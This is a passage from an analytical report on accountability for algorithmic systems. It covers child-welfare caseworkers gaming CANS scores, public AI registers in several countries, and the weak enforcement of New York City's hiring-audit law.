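Foster parents' pay fell as a child improved, which penalised those who helped the child recover. If they objected to the new rate, caseworkers altered the child's CANS scores to raise it, partly because the child might otherwise have to move to another home. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees described CANS as a tool for setting rates, and half said that new caseworkers learned from colleagues and experience how to game it. One supervisor said there was "little to no attention paid to mental health needs".

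Caseworkers' annual performance reviews depended partly on submitting the scores on time. The agency could therefore have complete, punctual records that exaggerated how ill the children were. An inspector who checked only whether the forms were there would find nothing wrong. Cobbe, Lee and Singh say that records must be accurate to support a review. But requiring people to keep records does not make the records accurate, especially if those people need a particular result.

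CANS is closer to a scored questionnaire than to a machine-learned model, but caseworkers changed the answers rather than the formula, and they could do the same with any model that relies on information they enter.

Another compulsory tool, for assessing the risk of sex trafficking, gave caseworkers less room for judgement. If they ticked three "at-risk" indicators, or a single more serious one, they had to refer the child to a specialist team. A case manager might then lose the case of a teenager whose trust she had spent months earning. The specialist team received so many unnecessary referrals that it had less time for the children who needed it. Most interviewees still said that the tool had taught them to notice warning signs they would otherwise have missed.

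Staff were much more positive about a tool that the agency had developed itself. Teams used it to score a child's situation in seven areas and discuss what to do next. The agency's leaders refused to combine the scores into one figure because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate a single measure. Eleven of the 20 interviewees said the tool added to an already heavy workload, but most liked the discussion it prompted. The comparison with CANS suggests that staff are more honest about a score when no money depends on it, but it cannot prove this because the tools also differed in who designed them, whether the law required them and whether people used them in a team.

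Working around a tool can also make decisions fairer. Research cited in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* found that a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made racially biased recommendations and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. The workers had been told little about how the tool worked, and together they made a game of guessing. An outsider who knew only that they often overrode the tool would have to ask them why to learn whether they were correcting its errors or had some other purpose.

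Saxena and colleagues heard about gaming from many people and spent months watching the work, so they can be fairly confident that it was normal at this agency, but their study does not show how many other agencies do the same. Fieldwork also depends on permission. Gagua chose the Dutch regulator partly because it was open to working with researchers, and an organisation with more to hide would probably have refused. The organisations in these studies may therefore be better than average, although even they had serious problems.

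### How keeping records changes the work

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general explanation for what happened with CANS. It builds on the work of Philip Agre, who argued in 1993 that before organisations record work on computers, they reorganise it so that computers can track it. He called this process "capture". In accountability capture, an organisation changes its procedures to produce records that can account for its systems, and its staff adjust to what those records will show.

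The main example is an employer that uses software to check whether hybrid workers come to the office. The employer may have to justify a dismissal, so it needs records of what the software measures and why. Agre's five phases then run roughly as follows:

1. *Analysis.* The employer studies employment law, job descriptions and performance targets, and decides which activities matter, such as visits to the office.
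2. *Articulation.* It turns these activities into rules that a computer can apply. A visit becomes a tap of an entry card, and too few taps over a certain number of days lead to a warning.
3. *Imposition.* It makes people work in the way that the rules assume, for example by adding a clause to their contracts that allows the monitoring.
4. *Instrumentation.* It sets up the means of collecting the data, and IT or personnel staff document how the software works. Employees begin to adapt to it.
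5. *Elaboration.* It stores and analyses the records, audits them, and adjusts the rules.

Some employees responded to such rules by "coffee badging", which means tapping in and leaving soon afterwards. Such evasion can lead employers to measure more. Amazon then set a two-hour minimum for visits, which also requires a record of when people leave.

Coffee badging illustrates Agre's original idea better than the new one. It is a reaction to monitoring, and employees might do it even if the employer kept no documentation about its software. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that such documentation could help employees discover the thresholds and avoid a warning, but give no case of this happening. CANS fits their argument better. The state needed a figure to support each payment, and caseworkers supplied the figure that would produce the payment they wanted.

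### A survey of 100 practitioners

Chappidi and colleagues also used a survey to look for signs of accountability capture. They recruited 400 professionals with software development experience through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in research. They invited those who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems to complete the full survey, and stopped once they had 100 responses, which came from 21 countries. Most respondents had five years' experience or less.

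| What respondents reported | Share of the 100 |
|---|---|
| Their organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It keeps some records by hand | 47% |
| Record-keeping led to changes in the organisation | 58% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Employees tried to push back against record-keeping or evade it | 23% |
| The organisation uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
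| It keeps records to comply with laws or regulations | 31% |

One respondent described people making "mass changes to information" to meet their performance targets, then reversing the changes after an audit. Others wrote that colleagues became less active or "depressed and less focused", and one mentioned an "Orwellian feeling".

Of the 58 people who saw changes in their organisation, 50 called them positive. Some of these changes are what accountability is supposed to achieve. One respondent said that employees became more serious about documenting what was relevant, and another that they took more care over customers' details. Changing how people work is not in itself a harm, and the survey gives no reason to think that most record-keeping backfires.

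But the respondents were judging the effect on their organisation, and a manager may welcome records that the people under observation resent. Evasion is also possible even where the responses are generally positive. If someone changes data before an audit and restores it afterwards, a colleague who does not know may sincerely report that record-keeping has improved. The figure of 23 per cent could therefore be too low. It could also make dishonesty seem more common than it is, because it combines deliberate falsification with complaints, reluctance and difficulty using the technology. Only one person reported the changes before an audit, and it is unclear from the quotation whether the audit concerned an AI system.

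The percentages are also a poor guide to organisations in general. Even a random sample of 100 would leave a margin of error of about eight percentage points either side of the 23 per cent. The respondents had chosen to join a research website and described their own experience, so nobody can calculate how far they differ from other practitioners. The survey had no comparison group, so changes that respondents attributed to record-keeping may have had other causes.

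Chappidi and colleagues count any record that could be used to give an account to somebody, including an employee's own manager. The most common reason for keeping records, which 74 per cent gave, was to monitor or improve how well the system worked. Many of the reported effects may therefore come from ordinary management rather than from the kind of accountability that courts and regulators demand. The two are hard to separate, though, because nearly half of the organisations use their records to monitor staff. Chappidi and colleagues suggest policies that restrict this use, and Dobbe similarly advises keeping safety judgements separate from performance reviews.

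### Who benefits from the record

Developers may keep better records if the records are useful to them. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos (2026), in *Engaged AI Governance*, studied a start-up that makes AI tools for training and supporting industrial workers. Its products did not count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case future ones did. In a 90-minute workshop, eight members of the development team discussed 14 requirements drawn from the Act and placed each on a chart by its likely impact and the effort it would take.

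The team welcomed the requirement to log what the system does because customers often described errors incompletely. With a log, one engineer said, "we can trace exactly what happened". The developers had wanted a logging tool anyway, so they installed one that also met the requirement. They placed technical documentation and formal risk management in the high-effort, low-impact part of the chart, which the researchers labelled the "Money Pit". The developers considered the value of the documentation "negligible" apart from compliance.

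Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos conclude that developers take a requirement seriously when they can see how it helps users or their own work, and are likely to treat it as box-ticking when it seems to help only auditors. This is a problem for accountability, since an auditor may need a document precisely because it records what the developers already know. The researchers accept that outside oversight still requires such evidence, and suggest explaining to developers how the same document could help them understand and improve their system.

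The workshop seems to have changed some attitudes. One participant had begun to see governance "less like a necessary evil". However, Jarvers was also the company's AI governance officer, so participants may have been polite when giving Jarvers their opinions. An outside researcher helped to run the session and took independent notes, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. Seven of the eight participants still agreed afterwards that governance competed with improving the product for time and resources. The study followed up three of the resulting tasks but did not test whether an outside auditor could rely on the records.

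## What public AI registers show and leave out

Outsiders can seldom read the logs and risk assessments that organisations keep about their AI systems. Gagua needed the Dutch regulator's permission, and Jarvers worked for the start-up. But anyone can read a public register of the AI systems that a government uses.

The Dutch municipality that de Troya and colleagues studied lists 18 systems in use and two retired ones in its register. One of the 18 is Avola, the program that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. Its entry covers the data Avola uses, the articles of law built into it, the caseworker's right to make the final decision, and how to complain or request documents. The municipality labels Avola high-risk and reports that it has assessed the program's effects on data protection and fundamental rights.

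Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities to publish AI registers, in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports that Britain introduced a national reporting standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in 2024. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022. By 2024, a survey had found 69 active registers worldwide. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, but systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section the public cannot see.

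*A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) reports that the Dutch national register held 1,507 records in the summer of 2026. The interior ministry wants 1,600 published descriptions in 2026, according to the government website NL Digital Government. Coverage has been uneven, however. More than half of the municipalities had registered nothing when Nieuwenhuizen (2025) examined Dutch practice in *Algorithm Registers*.

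Whoever runs a register also has to decide which systems belong on it. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act exclude logistic regression, a common statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, from the definition of AI. A fraud score built with it could therefore stay off any register that adopts the Act's definition, however much it affected people. In *Dutch Comfort*, Cath and Jansen (2021) objected that Amsterdam and Helsinki had listed mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out sensitive ones such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing.

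### Canada's first federal register

Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025. It lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200 departments and agencies. About 86 per cent of the systems are for government employees. Each entry has fields such as the system's name, description, users, status, capabilities, data sources, developer and results. Another field shows whether the system draws on "personal information banks", the government's collections of data about individuals.

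For *Bureaucratic Silences*, one researcher read every entry and coded its wording under the headings of the ADMAPS framework. When coding for uncertainty, for example, the researcher noted words such as "pilot", and also noted when the entry for a system in regular use had no such words. Three colleagues discussed the codes and helped settle disagreements. The team did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed. This is accepted practice in interpretive research, but it means readers have to trust the team's judgement of what is missing.

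The entries describe what the software can do and how much time it should save, but they rarely mention training, even for tools that support medical or security decisions. Some agencies openly present a system as an experiment, while others stress accuracy or do not mention errors. The Canada Border Services Agency's entry for SSAName3 is among the most worrying. This tool searches many datasets for matches and flags high-risk travellers and goods. It uses 28 personal information banks, more than any other system on the register. The entry contains almost nothing about how officers interpret a flag, so a traveller cannot tell whether a flag obliges officers to act or is one hint among several.

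None of the form fields listed in *Bureaucratic Silences* covers training, discretion or error, so an official could have completed the whole form conscientiously and still left out all three. The people who designed the form are responsible for much of this gap. It matters less for the many systems among the 409 that only search, translate or summarise documents for staff, because the public has less need to know how an employee exercises discretion over a translation than over a border search.

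A study of this kind examines only descriptions of systems. Border officers may have had excellent training in SSAName3 that went unrecorded, or they may have had none. Only fieldwork, an inspection or an inquiry could establish which is true. The other register studies have the same limit.

The register's descriptions also can't inform readers about systems it doesn't list. The immigration department uses software called Chinook to process applications for visas, study permits and work permits, but the register has no entry under that name. The department may have left Chinook out or described it in other words. The researchers could notice the missing name only because others had already documented Chinook's use.

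### Three releases of the American inventory

American federal agencies have to publish inventories of their AI uses, and the White House budget office combines them into a single file. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) compares three releases of this file and reports that the file grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The number of fields rose from 10 to 62, then fell to 36.

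The releases have no lasting identifiers, so the researchers first had to work out which entries described the same system. They linked entries with matching titles, then gave each remaining pair from the same agency a similarity score:

*S* = 0.72 *S*<sub>title</sub> + 0.20 *S*<sub>description</sub> + 0.08 *S*<sub>bureau</sub>

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 1, and the bureau is the office within the agency. One researcher then checked the best candidate matches by hand, accepting "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system (score 0.51) but rejecting "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool" (0.48). The team linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, and 150 across all three years. An unlinked entry may be a new system or an old one that an agency renamed beyond recognition, so the findings about change apply only to linked entries.

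Some information disappeared because the form changed. In 2024 agencies had to state whether documentation of a system was available for review, and only 17 per cent of entries reported that it was complete. They also had to state whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. The 2025 form dropped both questions and added one about operator training, but only for deployed systems in the highest risk category. Of those entries, 18 per cent reported that training was established. The Department of Justice reported training "in progress" for all its entries, and the Department of Veterans Affairs left the question blank for all its entries.

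American agencies now list common commercial products in a separate file, where they tick the tasks they use them for. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the form has no questions about what data they give it or who checks its output. Even when an agency knows that its staff use Copilot, the public learns only that they do and for which tasks. In Britain, a council itself may not know when a worker pastes case notes into a chatbot.

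Other information disappeared because agencies reclassified their systems. In 2024 they had to label each use that could significantly affect people's rights, their safety, or both. In 2025 a single "high-impact" label, defined by the same kinds of effects, replaced those two labels. Of the 272 uses that were linked across the two years and had one or both labels in 2024, 228 became high-impact and 44 did not. Agencies no longer had to answer questions about impact assessments, monitoring and appeals for those 44.

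For 16 of the 44, an agency conceded that the use was presumed to be high-impact and had to justify deciding otherwise. Agencies moved the other 28 straight to "not high-impact", a larger change that required no justification, and gave none for 18 of them. The written justifications provided little more information. The whole 2025 inventory contained 109, with only 69 different wordings. The Department of Justice used the same sentence, which repeated the official definition, for all 32 of its entries in this category.

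Some of these decisions may have been right. Agencies that were unsure in 2024 had an incentive to classify cautiously, and 13 linked uses moved the other way, from neither label to high-impact. But a reader cannot tell whether an agency corrected a mistake or changed a label for convenience. PATTERN, a tool that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending, appears twice in the 2025 inventory. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

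Agencies also changed whether they answered questions that stayed on the form. Das and colleagues looked at four questions that agencies had to answer for the same uses in both 2024 and 2025. The Department of Justice supplied 89 per cent of the answers that newly appeared in 2025, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 84 per cent of those that disappeared. Justice left the question about personal information blank for every use in 2024 and answered it for every use in 2025. Veterans Affairs answered it for nearly all of its entries in 2024 and for none of 159 in 2025.

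When a whole department's answers change at once, the department has most likely started filling in the form differently, rather than changed dozens of separate systems. The number of blanks is therefore a poor measure of whether federal AI is becoming more transparent, because it mostly reflects the habits of two departments. Some blanks were also temporary. After a deadline in April 2026, Veterans Affairs completed its risk-management answers for most uses and moved the others to categories that no longer required them. The combined file does not distinguish late answers from those an agency never intends to give.

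### What happened to one entry

The Department of Homeland Security used a tool called Hurricane Score in managing people's cases. The department conceded that a wrong score could leave someone facing conditions that were too harsh or too light. The entry changed between two releases as follows:

| | 2024 release | 2025 release |
|---|---|---|
| Possible errors | False positives and bias | False positives |
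| Country of origin | Listed among the features the model uses | Not listed |
| Contesting the outcome | An established fallback and escalation process | No appeal, because the law precludes it |

The 2025 entry also described the score as "one of many factors". In a July 2026 update, the department listed the tool as retired. Das and colleagues found no explanation for any of the revisions between the two releases.

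A person with a score who read the entry in 2024 would have thought they could contest the score. A year later, they would have read that they could not, with no sign that the entry had ever said anything different. Both answers might be true, because the 2024 question was about a "fallback and escalation process" and the later one was about an appeal process. A department can let staff escalate a complaint internally even where the law bars a formal appeal.

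The missing country of origin is just as hard to interpret. Developers may have removed it from the model, which may have made the tool fairer, or an official may have removed it only from the description, which would have deprived the public of a fact it needed. The two releases would look the same in either case. A dated note with a one-sentence reason for each change would have shown which happened.

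Das and colleagues call this "palimpsestic accountability", after manuscripts that scribes scraped clean and wrote over. The comparison fits, except that a palimpsest has the older writing on the same page. To see an older register entry, a reader must know that an earlier file exists, find it, and recognise the right entry without an identifier.

### Questions that are not on the form

Das and Guha compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries to learn whether other countries' registers have similar gaps. They sorted the fields into 23 common types and distinguished *structural omissions*, where the form has no field for the information, from *reporting omissions*, where the agency leaves a field blank. The gap over training in Canada seems to be mostly structural, and the blanks at Veterans Affairs are reporting omissions.

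Every register in the comparison includes the system's name and the organisation responsible for it, and most include a description and a status. Only the American inventory has a field for appeals. Only the Dutch and American registers have a field for risks, only the French and Dutch have one for the legal basis, and only the French and American have one for evaluation by outsiders. Someone would need these facts to challenge a system or to judge whether anyone independent had checked it.

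The count leaves out registers run by single cities, some of which cover appeals better. Avola's entry includes information about complaints, and nine European cities jointly developed a standard with a field for ways to object, which national governments could adopt.

A longer form does not guarantee more information. The American inventory has 21 of the 23 types of field, but agencies filled in only 55 per cent of them on average. Argentina's register has only five types, and all of its fields are complete. Argentina would therefore rank above the United States by share of completed fields, although Argentina's form has no place for most of what an affected person might ask.

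Das and Guha also compared national registers with a separate European collection of public-sector AI projects. For the Netherlands, they could confirm only nine systems in both the national register, which had 1,507 records, and the collection, which had 168. Norway had the largest overlap, with 48 systems in common, but these made up little more than a quarter of its national list. The true overlap is probably larger, because the same system can have different names in different places. Even so, the gap is too wide to treat the number of entries in a register as the number of systems a government uses.

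Germany has no comprehensive national register. Peljto and colleagues turned a detailed proposal for one into a checklist and applied it to two existing websites. They marked each item as present, partly present, absent or impossible for an outsider to check. The first, Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI opportunities"), is for the federal administration. It opened in January 2025 with 46 working systems and had 115 by May 2026. The second, Plattform Lernende Systeme ("learning systems platform"), presents 1,305 AI projects, mainly from research and industry.

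Both sites covered basic facts, such as a system's purpose, reasonably well. The first gave each system a risk classification but no details of how it was reached, and its fields for data protection assessments were empty for every system the researchers analysed. The second had nothing on risks. Participation in both is voluntary.

The checklist is crude, because a missing logo counts as much as a missing assessment of fundamental rights. It is also a little unfair to the second site, which is meant to promote innovation rather than hold public bodies to account. The criticism of the first site is stronger, because its stated role is to be a central transparency register. Peljto and colleagues conclude that it mainly helps administrators exchange information with one another.

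### Whom a register serves

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers, and Cath and Jansen replied in a commentary that called such efforts "ethics theater". They argued that registers make AI seem normal by separating it from the politics of its use, even though welfare systems had already shown how dangerous it could be. *Bureaucratic Silences* likewise warns that selective disclosure can look like accountability and reassure people without giving them a way to challenge a decision.

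The omissions from registers are well documented, but there is weaker evidence that registers give readers too much confidence. *Bureaucratic Silences* analyses register entries rather than their readers, so it cannot show this effect. Kemper and Kolkman's fieldwork suggests that a register may have very few readers, which would limit how many people it could mislead.

Nieuwenhuizen views registers more favourably, because she found that registering a system made civil servants think about whether it was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. But Dutch oversight bodies and campaign groups told her that the published information was of limited use, and only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. She therefore calls registers a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" for public organisations and not, at present, a meaningful tool for transparency.

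This seems fair, though she describes the effect on officials only as a potential one. The effect also depends on when they fill in the form. Officials who have to justify a system before buying it can still decide against it, but once it has run for five years they have a strong incentive to find a justification. The German proposal would cover only systems that are or have been in use. The Dutch standard permits earlier registration but doesn't require it.

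Officials who reconsider a system are questioning only themselves, which is not accountability in Bovens's sense. Still, even a misleading register gives persistent critics something to check, which the charge that registers are theatre overlooks. Das and colleagues could count the 44 reclassified uses only because the government had published both lists.

Nieuwenhuizen proposes writing registers for intermediaries, such as oversight bodies and watchdog groups, if the aim is to hold governments to account. Most of these readers will be professionals. In 2024, Rotterdam's Court of Auditors criticised that city's register because it was unclear whom it was meant to inform. An entry short and simple enough for a general reader contains nothing an auditor or journalist can use, and few citizens will understand an entry technical enough for those professionals.

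De Troya and colleagues showed Avola's register entry to two people from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society groups. The entry listed two assessments of Avola, with only a "Yes" for each. The civil society participants wanted to know who had taken part, when, and whether the results still applied to the current version of the software. The researchers obtained the full fundamental rights assessment and found that it also lacked detail. When asked how the municipality measured errors, the answer given was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them. Publishing the assessment would have revealed that nobody had counted Avola's errors.

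The ombudsman's staff instead asked whether citizens could tell which data the municipality was using and which department would handle a request for documents. One of them said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power". "Intermediaries" are therefore not a single audience either, and an entry that satisfied the campaigners might be of little use to an ombudsman.

Peljto and colleagues suggest serving several audiences by keeping the register entry short and linking to technical documents for readers who want them. The municipality could also attach its full impact assessments, so that a campaigner would not need a freedom-of-information request to read them. This would take little work where the documents already exist, and an empty link would at least show that a document is missing.

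Some details would still have to stay out of public view. The Dutch competition and consumer regulator, the ACM, told NL Digital Government that it describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms because companies that knew exactly how they worked could undermine its supervision. But the ACM could give a court or an auditor a fuller, confidential version of the same entry.

The American researchers mostly recommend ways to preserve a register's history. They want a permanent identifier for every system, a log of changes to the form, a reason for every reclassification, and separate labels for answers that are late, withheld or no longer required. They also want agencies to describe human oversight in terms of what reviewers see, how much time and training they have, and whether they can reject an output. Canada has an early chance to adopt these ideas in its second federal register,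 which is due by the end of 2026 and will replace the first. If the new entries don't link to the old ones, anyone checking whether the border agency has changed its account of SSAName3 will have to find both versions and compare them line by line.

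## New York City's hiring-audit law in practice

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to have an outside auditor test it for bias and to publish the results. This is stricter than a public register, where a government chooses what to write about its own systems. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), no jurisdiction had previously required such audits of commercial systems.

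### What the law requires

Local Law 144 of 2021 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" to fill jobs based at an office in the city. The agency that enforces it sets out three main duties in a guide, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023):

- *Audit.* An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor, have a direct financial interest in either, or have helped to develop or use the tool. The city does not approve auditors.
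- *Publication.* The employer must post a summary of the latest results on its website, including the source of the data, the figures for each group by sex and race, and the number of people whose group is unknown.
- *Notice.* The employer must tell applicants who live in the city, ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses. One general notice on its careers page is enough.

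The notice must also explain how to request a reasonable accommodation under other laws. Beyond that, Wright and colleagues point out that the employer need not offer a human alternative, so an applicant who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere. The vendor has no duties under the law, although it may commission an audit for its customers to use.

The law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two employers could therefore use the same Eightfold score, but only one might need an audit. Software that searches a database of CVs for people to invite to apply is exempt, because those people have not yet applied.

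As sociotechnical writers advise, this definition depends on what an organisation does with a score as well as on the code. It also makes the law hard to check from outside, because the employer decides for itself how much weight its recruiters give the score. Wright and colleagues note that the law provides no formal way to challenge that decision.

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation of Local Law 144, but it relies on complaints to find violations, and applicants cannot sue under the law. The department also cannot penalize an employer for an audit's results. An employer that publishes an audit showing that its tool selects women half as often as men has complied with Local Law 144. It may have broken an anti-discrimination law, but other bodies, such as the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforce those laws.

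### Working out the impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4, and the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not require employers to meet it.

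Now suppose that another 40 people applied without stating their sex, and that 10 of them advanced. The auditor must report that there were 40 such people but leaves them out of the ratio, and the city forbids auditors to guess their sex with software. The true ratio depends on who they were:

| The 40 unknown applicants | Men who advanced | Women who advanced | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
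| Left out, as in the audit | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 |
| All women | 50 of 100 | 50 of 140 | 0.71 |
| All men | 60 of 140 | 40 of 100 | 0.93 |
| The 10 who advanced were men, the other 30 women | 60 of 110 | 40 of 130 | 0.56 |

A tool whose audit reports 0.8 could thus comfortably meet the four-fifths rule or fall far short of it.

### Looking for the audits

Five months after enforcement began, 155 students working with Wright and colleagues acted as job seekers and looked for the documents the law requires. Of the 391 employers they checked, 18 had posted an audit report and 13 had posted a notice.

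These figures do not show that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law. An employer with no report on its website may use no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and not published the results. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document is a breach, and so cannot count the employers that fail to comply.

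An employer could spend less by keeping an audit secret than by publishing it. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost much more. No federal body has promised to protect employers from lawsuits over what they publish. An employer with poor ratios therefore has more reason to stay silent than one with good ratios.

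The published figures fit this suspicion. The search found 13 different reports containing 386 impact ratios, and 96 per cent of the ratios were above 0.8. The software may treat groups that evenly, or employers with worse results may have published nothing. Either way, the published ratios are a poor guide to how hiring software treats applicants across the city.

### What the published audits contain

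Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed auditors and analysed public comments on the draft rules. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that Groves's team found industry lobbying had influenced the definition of a covered tool and the decision to test only for race and sex, not for disability, pregnancy or age. The auditors said they struggled to get the data they needed and feared that loose rules would let dishonest companies pick flattering data. Auditors have a commercial interest in stricter rules, so their complaints need other evidence to support them, and the audits themselves provide some.

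Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting these audits because the city keeps no central list. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. They found audits for only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98 per cent of these companies use software to track applicants. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because tracking software doesn't necessarily score applicants and not every company hires in New York, but much of the gap remains unexplained.

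Some audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. Three quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, but the law lets an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the report. Reports from JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seemed to share results from the same analyses.

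Another 16 per cent of the reports used test data, which the city allows when there are too few real records. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores will average about the same for every group however biased the tool is, so an audit of this kind cannot detect bias in the tool.

Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits. This is consistent with the earlier finding that 96 per cent of ratios were above 0.8, because each audit contains many ratios, one for each sex, race and combination of the two. If each ratio had an independent 4 per cent chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 18 ratios would have a 52 per cent chance of including at least one. A single low ratio for a small group may therefore be due to chance. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather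 than by sex alone.

Missing data make the results harder still to interpret. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. To calculate how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues assumed, for each group in turn, that every unknown applicant belonged to it and that either none or all of them had been successful. In the example with 40 unknown applicants, this would put the women's ratio between 0.57 and 1.14. Under these assumptions, 70 per cent of the ratios they tested could have been below 0.8.

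They acknowledge that this is an extreme case. When they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the share fell to 28 per cent. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report how many of the unknown applicants advanced, which would narrow the range with almost no extra work. If an audit reports that 10 of the 40 advanced, the ratio assuming all 40 were women is a single value, 0.71, rather than a range.

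The audit can also miss disparities when a tool gives scores. It compares the share of each group that scored above the median, but employers seldom choose people this way. Suppose that 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a perfect ratio of 1. If recruiters open only the top 20 applications, and 14 of those are from men, women's chance of being read is less than half of men's (a ratio of 0.43). The audit would correctly report a ratio of 1 but miss this disparity. It could catch the disparity by reporting the ratio at the cut-off the employer uses.

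Some employers and auditors also overwrite old audits by posting new ones at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports for 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report for 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool remains in use. Some of the other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool.

### How the city enforced it

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had examined the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

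These violations are only potential, because nobody has ruled on the cases. But even if half of them turned out not to be violations, the department would have missed most of the actual violations in documents it had already read. It had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had helped write the rules. According to DLA Piper, these companies had all published something, so the review provides little evidence about the much larger number that published nothing.

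The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline (2026). Misrouted calls may be one reason, but they cannot be the main one. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, operators misrouted 75 per cent of them and the calls never reached the department. If operators misrouted real complaints at the same rate, only about eight people called in two years, in a city with millions of workers.

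A more likely reason is that applicants seldom know they have anything to complain about. In its guide, the department asks them for the tool's name and type, any notice they received and the suspected violation. An applicant who was illegally given no notice would have to identify software that nobody had told them about. Relying on complaints therefore works worst for the most complete violations, where the employer has neither published an audit nor notified anyone.

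The department's own explanation was a lack of expertise and money. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), its then head told the city council that the department was "not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources for the task. Mayuga also said that there had not been a significant number of complaints, and promised to continue an "education-first approach". The lack of expertise and resources is a fair defence of the officials, who were enforcing a new kind of audit without specialist staff. The point about complaints is weaker, given what happened to the test calls.

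The department agreed to most of the recommendations in the Comptroller's review. According to DLA Piper, it committed to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview companies and ask them to demonstrate their tools. The interviews and demonstrations would matter most, because they could show how an employer uses a score, which a published audit does not.

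The department also changed in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as well as a larger budget, more staff and a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools, among other things. In a speech that autumn, Levine stressed enforcing existing laws on AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

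New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires research into how such tools affect employees, and a bill introduced in May would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. So far, the evidence of change consists of promises, money and stated priorities. Inspections and penalties under Local Law 144 would be better evidence.

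### Three explanations for the missing audits

The simplest explanation for the shortage of published audits is that the law covers few tools. It defines them narrowly, and Wright and colleagues found no vendor that appeared to offer a tool to completely replace human judgement in hiring. If most recruiters treat a score as one factor among several, the law does not require most employers to conduct or publish an audit.

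Employers may also decide that the law does not cover them. A company can write in its hiring policy that the score is only one factor, while its recruiters have time to read only the applications at the top of the list. The score then decides the outcome for everyone further down, and an inspector could reasonably conclude that the law applies. The company need not be lying, since its lawyers may have read the policy without ever watching a recruiter work. The fieldwork on caseworkers and council staff shows how far practice can differ from policy.

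The last possibility is that employers know the law covers them and ignore it because nobody checks. In mid-2025, two years after enforcement began, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the department.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the second depends partly on the third, since a doubtful classification is safe only while nobody questions it. The published audits cannot separate them, because the employers in question have published none. Records from inside those employers could:

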